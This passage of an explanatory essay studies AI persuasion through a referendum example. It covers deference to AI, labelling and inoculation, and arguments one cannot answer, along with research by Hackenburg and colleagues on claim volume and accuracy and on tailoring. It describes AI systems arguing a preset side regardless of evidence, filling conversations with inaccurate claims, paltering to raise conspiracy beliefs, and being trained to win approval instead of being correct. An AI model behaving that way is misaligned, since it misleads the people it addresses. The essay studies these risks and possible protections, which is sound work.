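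Track records are also unavailable here, since nobody can count how often an adviser has been right about fairness without already knowing which answers are right. Agreement and credentials lose most of their value too, because nobody can independently confirm that the people who agree, or who award the credentials, are reliable.

The resident still knows what she cares about, and she can test a principle against other cases. If the AI says that people should pay for the harm their journeys cause, she can ask herself whether she would apply that to a nurse travelling to a night shift, and so check whether the principle fits her other convictions. But a very skilled arguer can also talk her out of each conviction that conflicts with the principle.

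### A well-meaning AI with a mistaken philosophy

Some writers on AI risk fear that this could happen on a much larger scale. An AI that sincerely wanted to help might develop moral principles that were extremely convincing but badly wrong, and persuade humanity to adopt them permanently. The AI wouldn't be deceiving anyone, so checking its honesty wouldn't reveal the problem.

Ordinary training could produce such an AI. Suppose a developer asks an AI for philosophical arguments and rewards it when professional philosophers rate them highly. The AI will learn to write arguments that philosophers find persuasive, which may not be correct. Philosophers are the people best placed to spot the mistakes, but the AI would have learned to win their approval.

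One suggested remedy is to penalise the AI whenever it wins approval for something provably wrong. The AI would have to be trained on questions with provable answers, and nobody knows whether that training would carry over to ethics. Even the person who suggested the remedy thinks it probably wouldn't work. Formal proofs help with some philosophical questions, but a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises, and people disagree about the premises.

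A more ambitious proposal is to solve metaphilosophy first, which means working out what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. AI could then help people catch their own errors by a standard that doesn't depend on what they find convincing. Supporters want a long pause in AI development, probably several decades, to make time for this work.

Critics reply that many people would judge any such standard by whether it contradicted their existing beliefs. Persuading them to accept it might then take methods that could persuade them of anything. There may also be no good metaphilosophy to find. Supporters answer that people might accept the standard before its conflicts with their beliefs emerged, and that even a failed search could explain why philosophy has no agreed test of correctness.

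The fear is speculative, and the experiments so far give some reason to doubt that a few conversations could do this. Most of the AI's effect on people's political attitudes had disappeared within ten months. People have also disagreed about ethics for thousands of years despite some very able persuaders, though those persuaders disagreed with one another. If leading AI systems share mistakes about ethics as they do on other tasks, people could hear the same error from every system they consulted. The point about training doesn't depend on any of these predictions, because rewarding approval on questions whose answers can't be checked favours convincing arguments whether or not they are right.

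### Deferring openly instead of being convinced

If the resident can't assess the arguments, it might be more honest for her to skip them and trust an AI with a good record. Lange examines the strongest version of this idea, which he calls AI preemptionism. On this view, a reliable AI's verdict should replace the user's own reasons rather than add to them.

The argument for always deferring to the AI is that overriding it can lead to more mistakes. Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions about traffic. A resident follows it except on the ten where she feels sure it is wrong, but it is right on eight of those. She gets 89 answers right, six fewer than if she had always deferred.

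Scholars disagree about whether an AI can have this kind of authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate they are. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the comparison with human experts against a similar objection. They say the comparison was meant only to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. For the resident, the AI's reliability matters more than whether it counts as an expert.

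Lange rejects full preemption for other reasons. A good record may lead users to think that the AI can't be wrong, or that it has already taken into account whatever they know. AI systems also show few of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people notice when a human authority has gone wrong. And users who drop their own reasons for an unexplained verdict are left with no basis of their own for the belief. Lange would have people defer by default but hold back in four situations:

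- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

The last condition can improve on complete deference. The resident might override the AI on only five questions, each time because she knew of something it had missed, such as a planned bridge closure. If the AI was wrong on four of those five, she would get 98 right.

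In one respect, open deference is better for the listener than persuasion. She knows that her belief rests on the AI's reliability, so if she later learns that its forecasts have been poor, she can drop everything she took from it. A listener whom the AI argued into the same belief thinks she holds it for reasons she weighed herself. She may therefore keep it after hearing the same news, even though she was never able to weigh those reasons.

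One advantage of arguments is that other people can examine them. A neighbour who is good with figures can spot the missing £4,000 in an argument but can do nothing with a bare verdict. An argument can also give the resident some understanding of the question, and she can explain her vote to people who disagree with her. An AI could offer both a verdict and an argument by stating its conclusion, its record on similar questions and its reasons, and by saying which reasons she has to take on trust.

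However, she can reasonably defer to an AI only on questions where it has a record of accurate answers. An impartial AI that had accurately forecast the effects of charges in other towns would deserve her trust on traffic and pollution. The campaign's AI would not, because somebody told it what to conclude. No AI has such a record on whether the charge is fair.

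## Checking whether the listener can resist

The resident can decline to accept an argument even if she can't find anything wrong with it. She may have a good reason to refuse, such as noticing that the speaker stands to gain from her vote, or she may just be stubborn. Stubbornness would lead her to reject true claims as well as false ones.

### Why people are hard to fool

In 2010 Dan Sperber and colleagues set out a theory of epistemic vigilance, the human capacities for judging whether to trust a speaker and believe a message. They argued that communication could not have lasted without them. If listeners had believed everything, speakers would have exploited them, and people would have done better to stop listening.

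The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier built on this theory in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), which collects evidence that most propaganda, advertising and preaching has changed few minds, because people distrust new claims that conflict with their beliefs or come from strangers.

That seems hard to reconcile with an AI that shifts strangers' views by about 13 points in fourteen minutes. But Mercier also holds that people are open to good arguments, even from speakers they don't trust, because they can assess an argument without taking the speaker's word for it. In a conversation, unlike on a poster, a persuader can answer a voter's particular doubts, so the theory gives some reason to expect one-on-one argument to work where broadcasting fails. The theory is less reassuring when listeners can't assess the arguments they hear.

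### Cues that an AI does not give off

People check the speaker as well as the argument. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, reviews the cues they use and argues that conversational AI upsets many of them:

| Cue | Why it helps with a human speaker | What changes with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | People who gain from being believed have a motive to mislead | The AI has no visible stake, and whoever pays for it may be out of sight |
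| Effort | A clear, detailed answer usually takes knowledge and work | The AI writes one in a second at almost no cost |
| Hesitation | People often slow down or hedge when they are unsure | The AI can be just as fluent when it is wrong |
| Consistency | False stories tend to contradict themselves or known facts | A capable AI can keep a long case consistent |
| Reputation | A neighbour who misleads people loses their trust | The AI has no standing in the town to lose |

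Maynard calls features such as fluency and patience "honest non-signals". The AI really is fluent and patient, but these features don't indicate what they would in a person. If a friend wrote three careful paragraphs about the resident's own commute, she could infer that the friend had thought about it. The same paragraphs from an AI look as if they took effort, so she may discount them less than she would a slogan.

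On this theory, people look for reasons to doubt what they hear and provisionally accept it if they find none. An AI therefore doesn't have to earn the resident's trust if nothing about it gives her reason to doubt it. *The sophist in the server* (2026) likewise describes AI systems as having no reputation to protect and no stake in an argument. Having no stake can make them look impartial, but it also means they lose nothing by being wrong.

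Maynard presents all this as a hypothesis that nobody has directly tested, and limits it to AI designed to be helpful. Putting the Yes campaign's name on the chat window would restore the most useful cue, because the resident would know whose interests the AI served. Consistency also still works to some extent. When Jones and colleagues had the models defend a false answer, GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded, though GPT-5 never did.

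People also learn new kinds of vigilance. They learned to discount advertisements over the twentieth century, and Maynard thinks they might do the same with AI if its errors were visible and easy to attribute to it. The effect of feedback in experiments by Jones and colleagues partly supports this, but the resident gets no feedback before the vote.

### Labels, warnings and inoculation

One simple protection is to tell people that an AI wrote what they are reading. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Each person was told that it came from an expert AI, that it came from a human policy expert, or nothing about its author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. More than nine in ten people believed the label they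 saw, but the labels did not significantly change how far their opinions moved.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) found a similar result in conversations. An AI argued with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The researchers varied whether they called it an AI or an expert, which implied a human, and whether it wrote in a more human tone. They found no evidence that either change weakened its effect, and concluded that its facts and evidence persuaded people.

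*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), a debate study, found that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of its arguments. But a reader can criticise an argument and still move towards its conclusion. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review of research on health information, reports mixed findings on AI persuasion and lists labelling among the many things that affect them.

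The resident can learn from these labels that an AI wrote the argument, but she most needs to know that the AI would have argued for the charge whatever the evidence showed. She could learn that from a warning about persuasive intent. Psychologists have long thought that people become more critical once they recognise an attempt to persuade them, but they may not recognise one when the AI presents itself as an assistant.

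Warnings also have limits. Maynard cites experiments in which people were more inclined to believe statements they found easy to process, even after an explicit warning. Seeing an adviser's bad record is a kind of warning too, and it didn't fully protect people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

Inoculation goes further than a warning. It shows people a misleading argument in advance and explains what is wrong with it, so that they recognise the argument when somebody uses it on them. Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this in 2017, in the climate experiment where a petition by supposed scientists cancelled the effect of the 97 per cent figure. Without the petition, that figure produced a gain of about 20 points in people's estimates of scientific agreement. The researchers gave two other groups some protection before they saw the petition:

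- One group read a general warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to make scientists seem divided. They kept about a third of the gain.
- The other group also learned that some signatures were fake, including Charles Darwin's, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the signatories had a background in climate science. They kept about two-thirds.

The detailed version worked better because it gave people a reason to reject that particular evidence. A town could likewise explain, before the campaign starts, that a study can make a charge look successful by counting cars only inside the charging zone. But whoever writes the explanation has to foresee the misleading argument, and an AI that can produce dozens of arguments may use one that nobody foresaw. Campaigns can also inoculate people against sound arguments. The psychologist William McGuire, who developed the method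 in the 1960s, designed it to make beliefs withstand attack, and it doesn't depend on whether the beliefs are true.

### Who resists better

Psychologists call the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking "need for cognition." In experiments going back to the 1980s, people with more of it were less impressed by weak arguments, but often more persuaded by strong ones.

A liking for hard thinking would help the resident against a clumsy campaigner. But against an AI whose false arguments seem as strong as its true ones, she might just follow more of the argument before agreeing with it.

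Maynard speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable because they use AI more, trust themselves to notice its mistakes, and are better at justifying whatever they have come to believe. The last point draws on research by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who found that people who were better with numbers disagreed more along party lines about politically charged data. But those people were defending views they already held, not adopting an AI's. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among listeners who knew more, which gives some reason to doubt that sophistication makes people easier to persuade.

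### Refusing an argument one cannot answer

If the resident can't rely on spotting bad arguments, she could make it a policy not to accept an argument merely because she can't answer it. Scott Alexander defends a version of this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). The essay opens with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, that is, of accepting a conclusion once given a valid argument for it. Alexander thinks people without this skill may be better off.

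In "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history, and finding him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Other eccentric historians were nearly as convincing, although their theories contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that in a field he didn't know, his finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was true, so he ignored the arguments and accepted what most archaeologists believed. "Learned helplessness" is a term from psychology for the way animals stop trying to escape after repeated failures.

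Alexander applies this policy only to carefully constructed arguments in fields where he knows little, and still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. The resident's chat about traffic forecasts is a case where the policy would apply. The policy also requires having someone else to trust, and the resident may find it harder to identify a consensus on a local road charge than Alexander did on ancient Egypt.

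In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl (2018) argues more boldly that we sometimes shouldn't be open-minded towards an argument, because we can know that it is misleading without knowing where it goes wrong. Being open-minded, in his sense, requires being willing to become less confident in the belief the argument challenges if we find the argument "apparently flawless", meaning that we have spent significant time with it, find every step compelling and can't expose a flaw.

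Everyone accepts that some arguments can be reasonably rejected by a person who can't find the flaw in them. Someone who can't find the mistake in a trick proof that 1 equals 0 should not start to doubt arithmetic. Fantl extends the point to controversial questions in politics, ethics, religion and science. When a person has strong support for a belief, her failure to find a flaw in one argument against it may be weak evidence that the belief is false.

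A listener's failure to find a flaw in an argument is weaker evidence that the argument is sound when the failure is less surprising. It is unsurprising that someone who has never studied statistics can't fault a statistical argument, even a bad one, so her failure shouldn't count for much. A statistician who can't fault it has more reason to worry. Fantl therefore thinks that an amateur can keep her knowledge where an expert might lose it, provided that her knowledge rests on something she is competent to judge.

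This protection also covers experts when the persuader is superhuman. If an AI can make an argument for a false claim look flawless even to a transport economist, the economist's failure to find a flaw is no longer surprising either. By Fantl's reasoning, the better the AI is at arguing for false claims, the less anyone has to change their mind when they can't answer its arguments.

However, Fantl's defence is for people who know something, and people who only think they know will use it too. They can't tell which group they are in by how sure they feel, since people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were often confident and wrong. A firm opponent of the charge could cite Fantl to dismiss every argument for it, including correct ones.

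The defence also does little for the resident, because she is undecided about the charge and so has no belief to protect. She may still know relevant facts. If she knows that the last bus leaves before her sister's night shift ends, she can reject an elegant argument that every driver has an alternative, even if she can't say which step is wrong.

### What a policy of refusal costs

Someone who refuses to change her mind whenever she can't answer an argument will also reject arguments that would have corrected her. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a participant who had resolved never to let a chatbot change her mind would have been safe from the AI that promoted the theories, but she would also have kept any false belief that the AI arguing against them could have corrected.

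How much the resident loses by ignoring an argument depends on who is making it. She loses little by ignoring a campaign's AI if she can get the same evidence from a source that didn't choose its side in advance. If she ignored every AI, or every argument about transport from anyone, she would be left with whatever she happened to think before.

Resisting arguments in general would do more harm if everybody did it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that people may respond to AI that can argue well for anything by becoming more stubborn and sceptical towards arguments in general. A neighbour with a sound objection to the charge would then be no more able to persuade people than the AI, although she had done nothing to deserve their distrust.

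### When being convinced stops counting as evidence

Alexander drew his conclusion about himself and a few unfamiliar fields. Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that AI could put everyone in that position on a wide range of questions. McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can tell when an argument has persuaded people, but often can't tell whether its conclusion is true. AI is therefore likely to become extremely persuasive without becoming equally truthful.
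2. AI systems will then produce many persuasive arguments that have false conclusions or don't give good reasons for true ones.
3. Those arguments will make up a large share of all the persuasive arguments that people meet.
4. An argument's persuasiveness will no longer be a good sign that the argument is sound.
5. People who believe something because such an argument persuaded them won't have knowledge, even if the belief is true.

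The fourth step supplies what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, information that removes a reason's support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. If the resident learns that her kitchen clock has stopped, she loses her reason to think it is ten past four, though it may well be that time.

Deller compares the problem to testing diamonds. Jewellers used to identify them by how well they conduct heat, until manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, a cheaper stone that also passes the test. Suppose that 95 of every 100 stones that pass are diamonds. If traders then add 900 pieces of moissanite, only 95 in 1,000 are. The test works as before, but a stone that passes is now probably moissanite, so somebody with a real diamond can no longer use the test to prove it. Honest people with sound arguments would face the same difficulty if listeners couldn't distinguish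 their arguments from unsound ones.

Deller argues that epistemic vigilance doesn't solve the problem. The problem remains if vigilant people still accept persuasive AI arguments. If they become so strict that they reject all of these arguments, they will reject the sound ones too and still be unable to learn from argument.

But vigilance can fall between those extremes. People may reject false arguments more often than true ones and still accept some false ones. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, confident participants rejected false arguments more often even without feedback, so being convinced by an argument still gave them some evidence that it was true. Deller's conclusion holds in full only where people reject true and false arguments equally often, as the unsure participants nearly did.

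### Does the argument prove too much?

Deller's argument relies on false but persuasive arguments being common, not merely possible. They have always been possible, so an argument that relied on that alone would strip all reasoning of its value, and would be mistaken. This matches a stricter view of defeaters in *Defeater Goes External*, which holds that merely suspecting a challenge exists isn't enough to defeat a belief, because the challenge needs reliable support of its own.

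McKenna raises a harder case. Intellectuals are good at writing persuasive arguments, and they argue for conclusions that can't all be true, so a fairly large share of their arguments must be bad. If Deller's reasoning is right, it seems nobody can learn anything from intellectuals either. McKenna thinks the best reply is that people produce arguments slowly and with effort, so there are few enough arguments for readers to examine.

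McKenna concludes that the problem comes from the quantity of AI arguments. They need only be about as persuasive as good human ones, as long as there are far too many to scrutinise. The comparison with diamonds supports this, because moissanite made the diamond test useless by flooding the market, without having to pass the test any better than a diamond does. This version of the argument also doesn't depend on predictions about how persuasive AI will become.

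Scarcity can't be the whole reply, though. If a reader found five philosophers equally persuasive but their theories were incompatible, at most one theory could be true, and she would be wrong to feel sure of whichever she had read last. Being persuaded is weak evidence in that case, even with only five arguments. So Deller's reasoning may be right about some intellectuals, but that doesn't mean people can learn nothing from them. A reader can check a historian's sources or repeat an economist's calculation, and the result is evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasive the author was.

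The argument about AI has the same limit. It removes only the support that a belief gets from an argument's persuasiveness. If the resident works out for herself that a fifth fewer drivers means £16,000 a day and not £20,000, it doesn't matter who suggested the calculation. Applying the argument about AI to itself doesn't defeat it either, because readers can investigate its main premise, which is about how many of the persuasive arguments they meet are bad.

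That premise is uncertain. The experiments show that AI can argue persuasively for false claims, but not how often people outside the laboratory meet such arguments. Someone who mostly asks a careful assistant neutral questions may meet few of them. But the resident doesn't need the general premise if she knows that a campaign chose her AI's side in advance and that the AI is almost as convincing when it is wrong. Those facts make being convinced by the AI weaker evidence that it is right, even if most other arguments are sound.

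### What a fair chance of resisting would require

A listener has a fair chance of resisting if she can keep out a bad argument without having to keep out good ones as well. For the resident, this would require at least the following:

- **Notice.** Before the chat starts, she learns that the AI will argue for the charge whatever the evidence, and who set it up to do so.
- **Freedom to stop.** She can leave or put off deciding without having to justify herself, and the AI doesn't pursue her.
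- **Permission to have no answer.** The AI doesn't treat her silence as agreement or tell her that she must accept whatever she can't refute.
- **Outside evidence.** She has time before the vote to consult a source that the campaign didn't choose.

Outside evidence can help even after a listener has changed her mind. In an earlier report of their experiments, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that a corrective conversation reversed the beliefs the AI had just induced. But the participants got the correction automatically, and a resident who feels sure of her view may never look for one.

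These conditions give her an opportunity to resist, but a town would still have to find out whether people can use it. Counting the listeners who stay unconvinced isn't enough, because a warning can make people harder to persuade without helping them tell true claims from false ones. Suppose the AI convinces 80 per cent of listeners when its claim is true and 70 per cent when it is false. If a warning cut those figures to 40 and 35, being convinced would be no better a sign of truth than before. A warning that cut them to 76 and 38 would prevent almost half of the false persuasion, and the AI would still convince nearly as many people of true claims. The town could run its test of the AI with and without each proposed warning, and adopt one that reduced belief in false claims much more than belief in true ones.

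## Counting the claims and the cost of checking them

A listener who can judge a claim, and is willing to withhold agreement until she has, still needs time to do it. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, remarked in 2013 that refuting bullshit takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. This is an adage, not a measurement, but it's plausible. Anyone can write in one sentence that traffic fell by a fifth in some city, but to check that, the listener has to find the figures, see who collected them and work out what else changed there that year.

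True claims can take as long to check as false ones, because she doesn't know which are which until she has checked. An honest persuader who makes dozens of claims therefore leaves her with much the same work as a dishonest one.

Debaters have long exploited this. In 1994 the anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the term "Gish gallop" for the creationist Duane Gish's habit of making so many arguments so quickly, good or bad, that his opponents had no time to answer them all. Some competitive debaters also speak extremely fast, because judges may penalise the other side for every argument it leaves unanswered. The resident doesn't have to judge the conversation that way, but the number of arguments may still affect her.

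### The number of arguments as a sign of strength

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students a message with either three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, in favour of a new graduation exam. Some students read that the exam would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years. According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, students with little at stake responded to the number of arguments and not to their quality. Students who might have to sit the exam responded to quality, so extra arguments made a strong message more persuasive to them and a weak one less so.

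Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that the habit of counting claims could come from experience. If strong messages have usually been longer and more detailed than weak ones, people may learn that length implies strength. That rule is of little use with an AI, which can write a long case for anything.

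The resident has a stake in the referendum, so the 1984 result implies that padding would backfire, but only if the added arguments seem poor to the resident. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo defined a strong argument as one that produced mostly favourable thoughts in people asked to think about it. An AI that can make a poor argument seem good would therefore avoid the backlash. Involvement also doesn't always make people indifferent to the number of arguments. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that highly involved readers changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two.

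They weren't necessarily making a mistake, since six good and independent reasons are better than two. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation when it beat the expert humans. The study suggests three explanations for why the number of claims predicted persuasion. Each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that appeals to a particular listener, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The resident would have the most reason to complain if the third were true, because padding could then have moved her just as far.

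Some of the evidence counts against the idea that the AI simply overwhelmed people. The number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, yet months later the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders had. Little of either effect remained, so this is only a hint that people had thought about what the AI told them.

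### What made 19 models more or less persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) had already reported the link between claims and persuasion. For that study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain with 76,977 adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant in the main condition talked to one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The models ranged from ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced at the time.

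A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, while a fixed 200-word message from it moved them by 6.1.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. The researchers estimate that training with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. Giving the AI information about the listener added 0.4 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than 1 point.

Instructions made a larger difference. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told the AI only to be as persuasive as it could, and the others recommended strategies such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most successful prompt, which told the AI to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Appeals to moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws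 out the listener's views before arguing, both did worse than the basic prompt.

The researchers also tested post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. One method trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Another had the system write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and send the one that a second AI, called a reward model, predicted would be most persuasive.

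| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Prompt to supply facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o; −14 and −10 for GPT-4.5 in two experiments |
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |

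The changes that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it produce more claims. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75 per cent among models that companies had already post-trained. The researchers randomized the prompts and the training but not the number of claims, so some other feature of information-heavy replies could account for part of the effect.

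Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, meaning an automated fact-checker scored them above 50 out of 100. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent under the information prompt and 78 per cent under the others. These shares imply nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation under the information prompt, compared with about two under the others. Newer models weren't reliably more accurate, since GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older.

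The researchers then estimated that using all the most persuasive settings together would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. With those settings the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30.0 per cent of them were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0 per cent. (An earlier version by Hackenburg and colleagues gave 22.1 claims and 29.7 per cent.) Multiplying these averages suggests that, roughly, inaccurate claims per conversation rise from one to nearly seven, and accurate ones from five to sixteen.

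The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one condition, the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. This is a weak test of whether lying works, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, inaccurate claims also did not predict more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A campaign that rewards its AI for being persuasive could therefore fill a conversation with errors without wanting to deceive anyone.

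### Fourteen minutes of talk and two hours of checking

Suppose the resident's AI makes 37 claims in a fourteen-minute conversation, and she needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 111 minutes, almost eight times as long as the conversation. At one minute per claim she would need 37 minutes, and at ten, more than six hours.

| Conversation | Claims | Time to check, at three minutes each |
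|---|---|---|
| Coached elite debater | Fewer than 5 | Less than 15 minutes |
| Average AI condition in the 2025 study | 5.6 | 17 minutes |
| AI held to human length and speed | 12 | 36 minutes |
| Most persuasive settings in the 2025 study | 22.5 | 68 minutes |
| AI writing at its own length and speed | 37 | 111 minutes |

Few voters would spend two hours on this, but she could check a sample. Suppose 6 of the 37 claims are wrong, which is close to the average rate of 16 per cent. If she picks five at random, the chance that all five are right is

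(31 × 30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (37 × 36 × 35 × 34 × 33) = 0.39

So in fifteen minutes she has a 61 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Ten checks would raise that to 87 per cent, and fourteen, which would take 42 minutes, to 96 per cent.

Finding an error is useful mainly as a warning about the AI. If she checked five claims, she would find 0.8 errors on average and miss about five. The one she finds may be trivial, such as the wrong year for another city's charge, and she may never check the forecast that persuaded her. In 39 per cent of cases she would find no errors and might trust the AI more than before, even though it had made six.

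### Limiting how much the AI writes

A cap on length or speed is the remedy with the most direct evidence, since the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers held it to human limits. By the arithmetic above, a cap that cut 37 claims to 12 would save the resident 75 minutes of checking, though she would still need 36 minutes.

The obvious objection is that most of what a cap removes is true. If 16 per cent of the claims are false, removing 25 of them keeps about four false claims and 21 true ones from her. People who talked to the capped AI also felt that they had learned less. A rule that protects voters by leaving them less informed is hard to defend, particularly if they then turn to a campaign leaflet that is less accurate than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues report that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

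But feeling informed is poor evidence of having learned something, because inaccurate claims produced that feeling just as accurate ones did. And information helps only if people can absorb it. The resident may remember more from 12 claims than from 37, or be better able to tell which ones matter.

The town could find out whether the extra claims help voters by running its test of the AI with and without a cap. A cap would deprive voters of useful evidence if the extra claims help the AI persuade them much more when it argues for the truth than when it is wrong, but they would lose little guidance if the claims help it equally in both cases.

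A default limit that the listener can lift avoids much of the objection. The AI would give a short answer and add more only when she asked, so she could still get any true information it had left out. It would have to avoid prompting her to ask, since an AI that ended every message by offering five more reasons would soon be back to 37 claims. Slowing the AI down without shortening its replies would withhold nothing, but the experiment limited speed and length together, so we can't tell from it whether slowing down alone is enough.

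Any cap would be hard to enforce. In the 2025 study, the reward model made a small, freely available Llama model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A campaign could run a model like that on its own computer, without the limits that large companies build into their models.

### Making the claims cheaper to check

The resident's sample would be more useful if she knew which claims the conclusion depended on. Suppose the case for the charge rests on five of the 37 claims, including the forecast that traffic will fall by a fifth, and one of the five is wrong. A random sample of five claims would have only a 14 per cent chance of including the wrong one. If the AI named the five, she could check them all in the same fifteen minutes.

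The AI would then have an incentive to name its safest claims, and to switch to other reasons if one failed. The campaign could prevent this by stating publicly, before the vote, which facts its case depends on. Opponents could object if it left out an important one.

Attaching a source to each claim saves the resident from searching for one, but the resident would still have to open it and see whether it supported the claim. If attached sources cut the time per claim from three minutes to one, checking all 37 would take 37 minutes, still more than twice as long as the conversation. A long row of references might also impress people as a long list of arguments does, whether or not they open any.

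Automated fact-checking could cover many more claims. An AI with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims in the 2025 study, which would have taken a person more than 23,000 hours at three minutes each. To test these ratings, Hackenburg and colleagues had two professional fact-checkers rate 198 of the study's AI-written messages. Their average ratings correlated at 0.84 with the automated ones. However, all 198 messages came from one model, and the researchers chose them to range from very inaccurate to very accurate. Such a wide range tends to raise a correlation, so agreement may be lower for ordinary conversations, in which most claims are true.

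A web search also can't confirm a figure that the council has never published. A fact-checker that rates claims one at a time won't catch what the AI left out, so it would miss the paltering in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, where an AI whose claims were almost all accurate still raised belief in conspiracy theories.

Whatever the method, checking takes the least work per person when many people share the result. A newspaper can check a campaign leaflet once for the whole town, but every conversation with an AI is different and nobody else sees it. If 1,000 residents each received 37 claims, checking them separately would take 1,850 hours, even though many of the claims would be repeats.

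The campaign could instead publish a list of factual claims, with sources, and restrict its AI to those claims. Journalists and the No campaign could then check each claim once, before anyone talked to the AI. The AI could still explain the claims at length, but if a voter asked about something not on the list, it would have to say it had no checked answer.

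## Examining how the argument is fitted to the listener

Even if the campaign restricts its AI to a published list of claims, the AI still chooses which claims to mention to the resident and how to present them. Anyone who explains things well fits the argument to the listener, so this check has to distinguish tailoring that helps her judge from tailoring that doesn't.

### Courtesy and selection

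The AI can explain the charge to the resident without jargon, using her own high street as the example. The argument stays the same, and she can judge it better. This is ordinary courtesy, provided the simpler version keeps any qualification that matters, such as the fact that traffic in another city fell only in the first year.

Answering a listener's objections is also a courtesy. If she is worried about her sister's night shift, a paragraph about shopkeepers doesn't help her. *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* distinguishes meeting an objection from persuading someone, since a speaker can defeat an objection by objective standards and still not be believed. A listener can also be persuaded by a smooth reply that doesn't meet her objection, in which case the AI hasn't shown her that courtesy.

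Persuaders need some justification for arguing from premises that their listeners hold but they themselves don't. Suppose the resident believes that people should pay for the public services they use. The campaign doesn't, but its AI presents the charge to her as a fee for using the road. The justification is that the AI is showing her what follows from her own convictions, which she can assess much better than a traffic forecast. This justification fails if the premise is a factual mistake. If she wrongly thinks that the council owns the buses, an AI that knows better shouldn't tell her that the charge will raise the council's bus profits. The AI also shouldn't pretend to share her premises, because she may take its agreement as extra support for them.

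The hardest practice to defend is choosing, for each person, the argument she will find hardest to resist. It may be hard to resist because it gives the best reason for someone in her position, or because she is poorly equipped to find its flaw.

In conversation, answering objections can turn into this kind of selection. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of AI persuaders, includes a dialogue in which a client complains that protest blocks traffic and bothers friends. The AI infers that practical considerations will persuade this client more than abstract principles, and switches to the concrete effects of protest. That answers the objection, but the AI has also learned which sort of argument works on this client. It matters more whether the AI then keeps answering whatever the client raises or avoids every subject on which the client is likely to disagree.

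### What a profile of the listener adds

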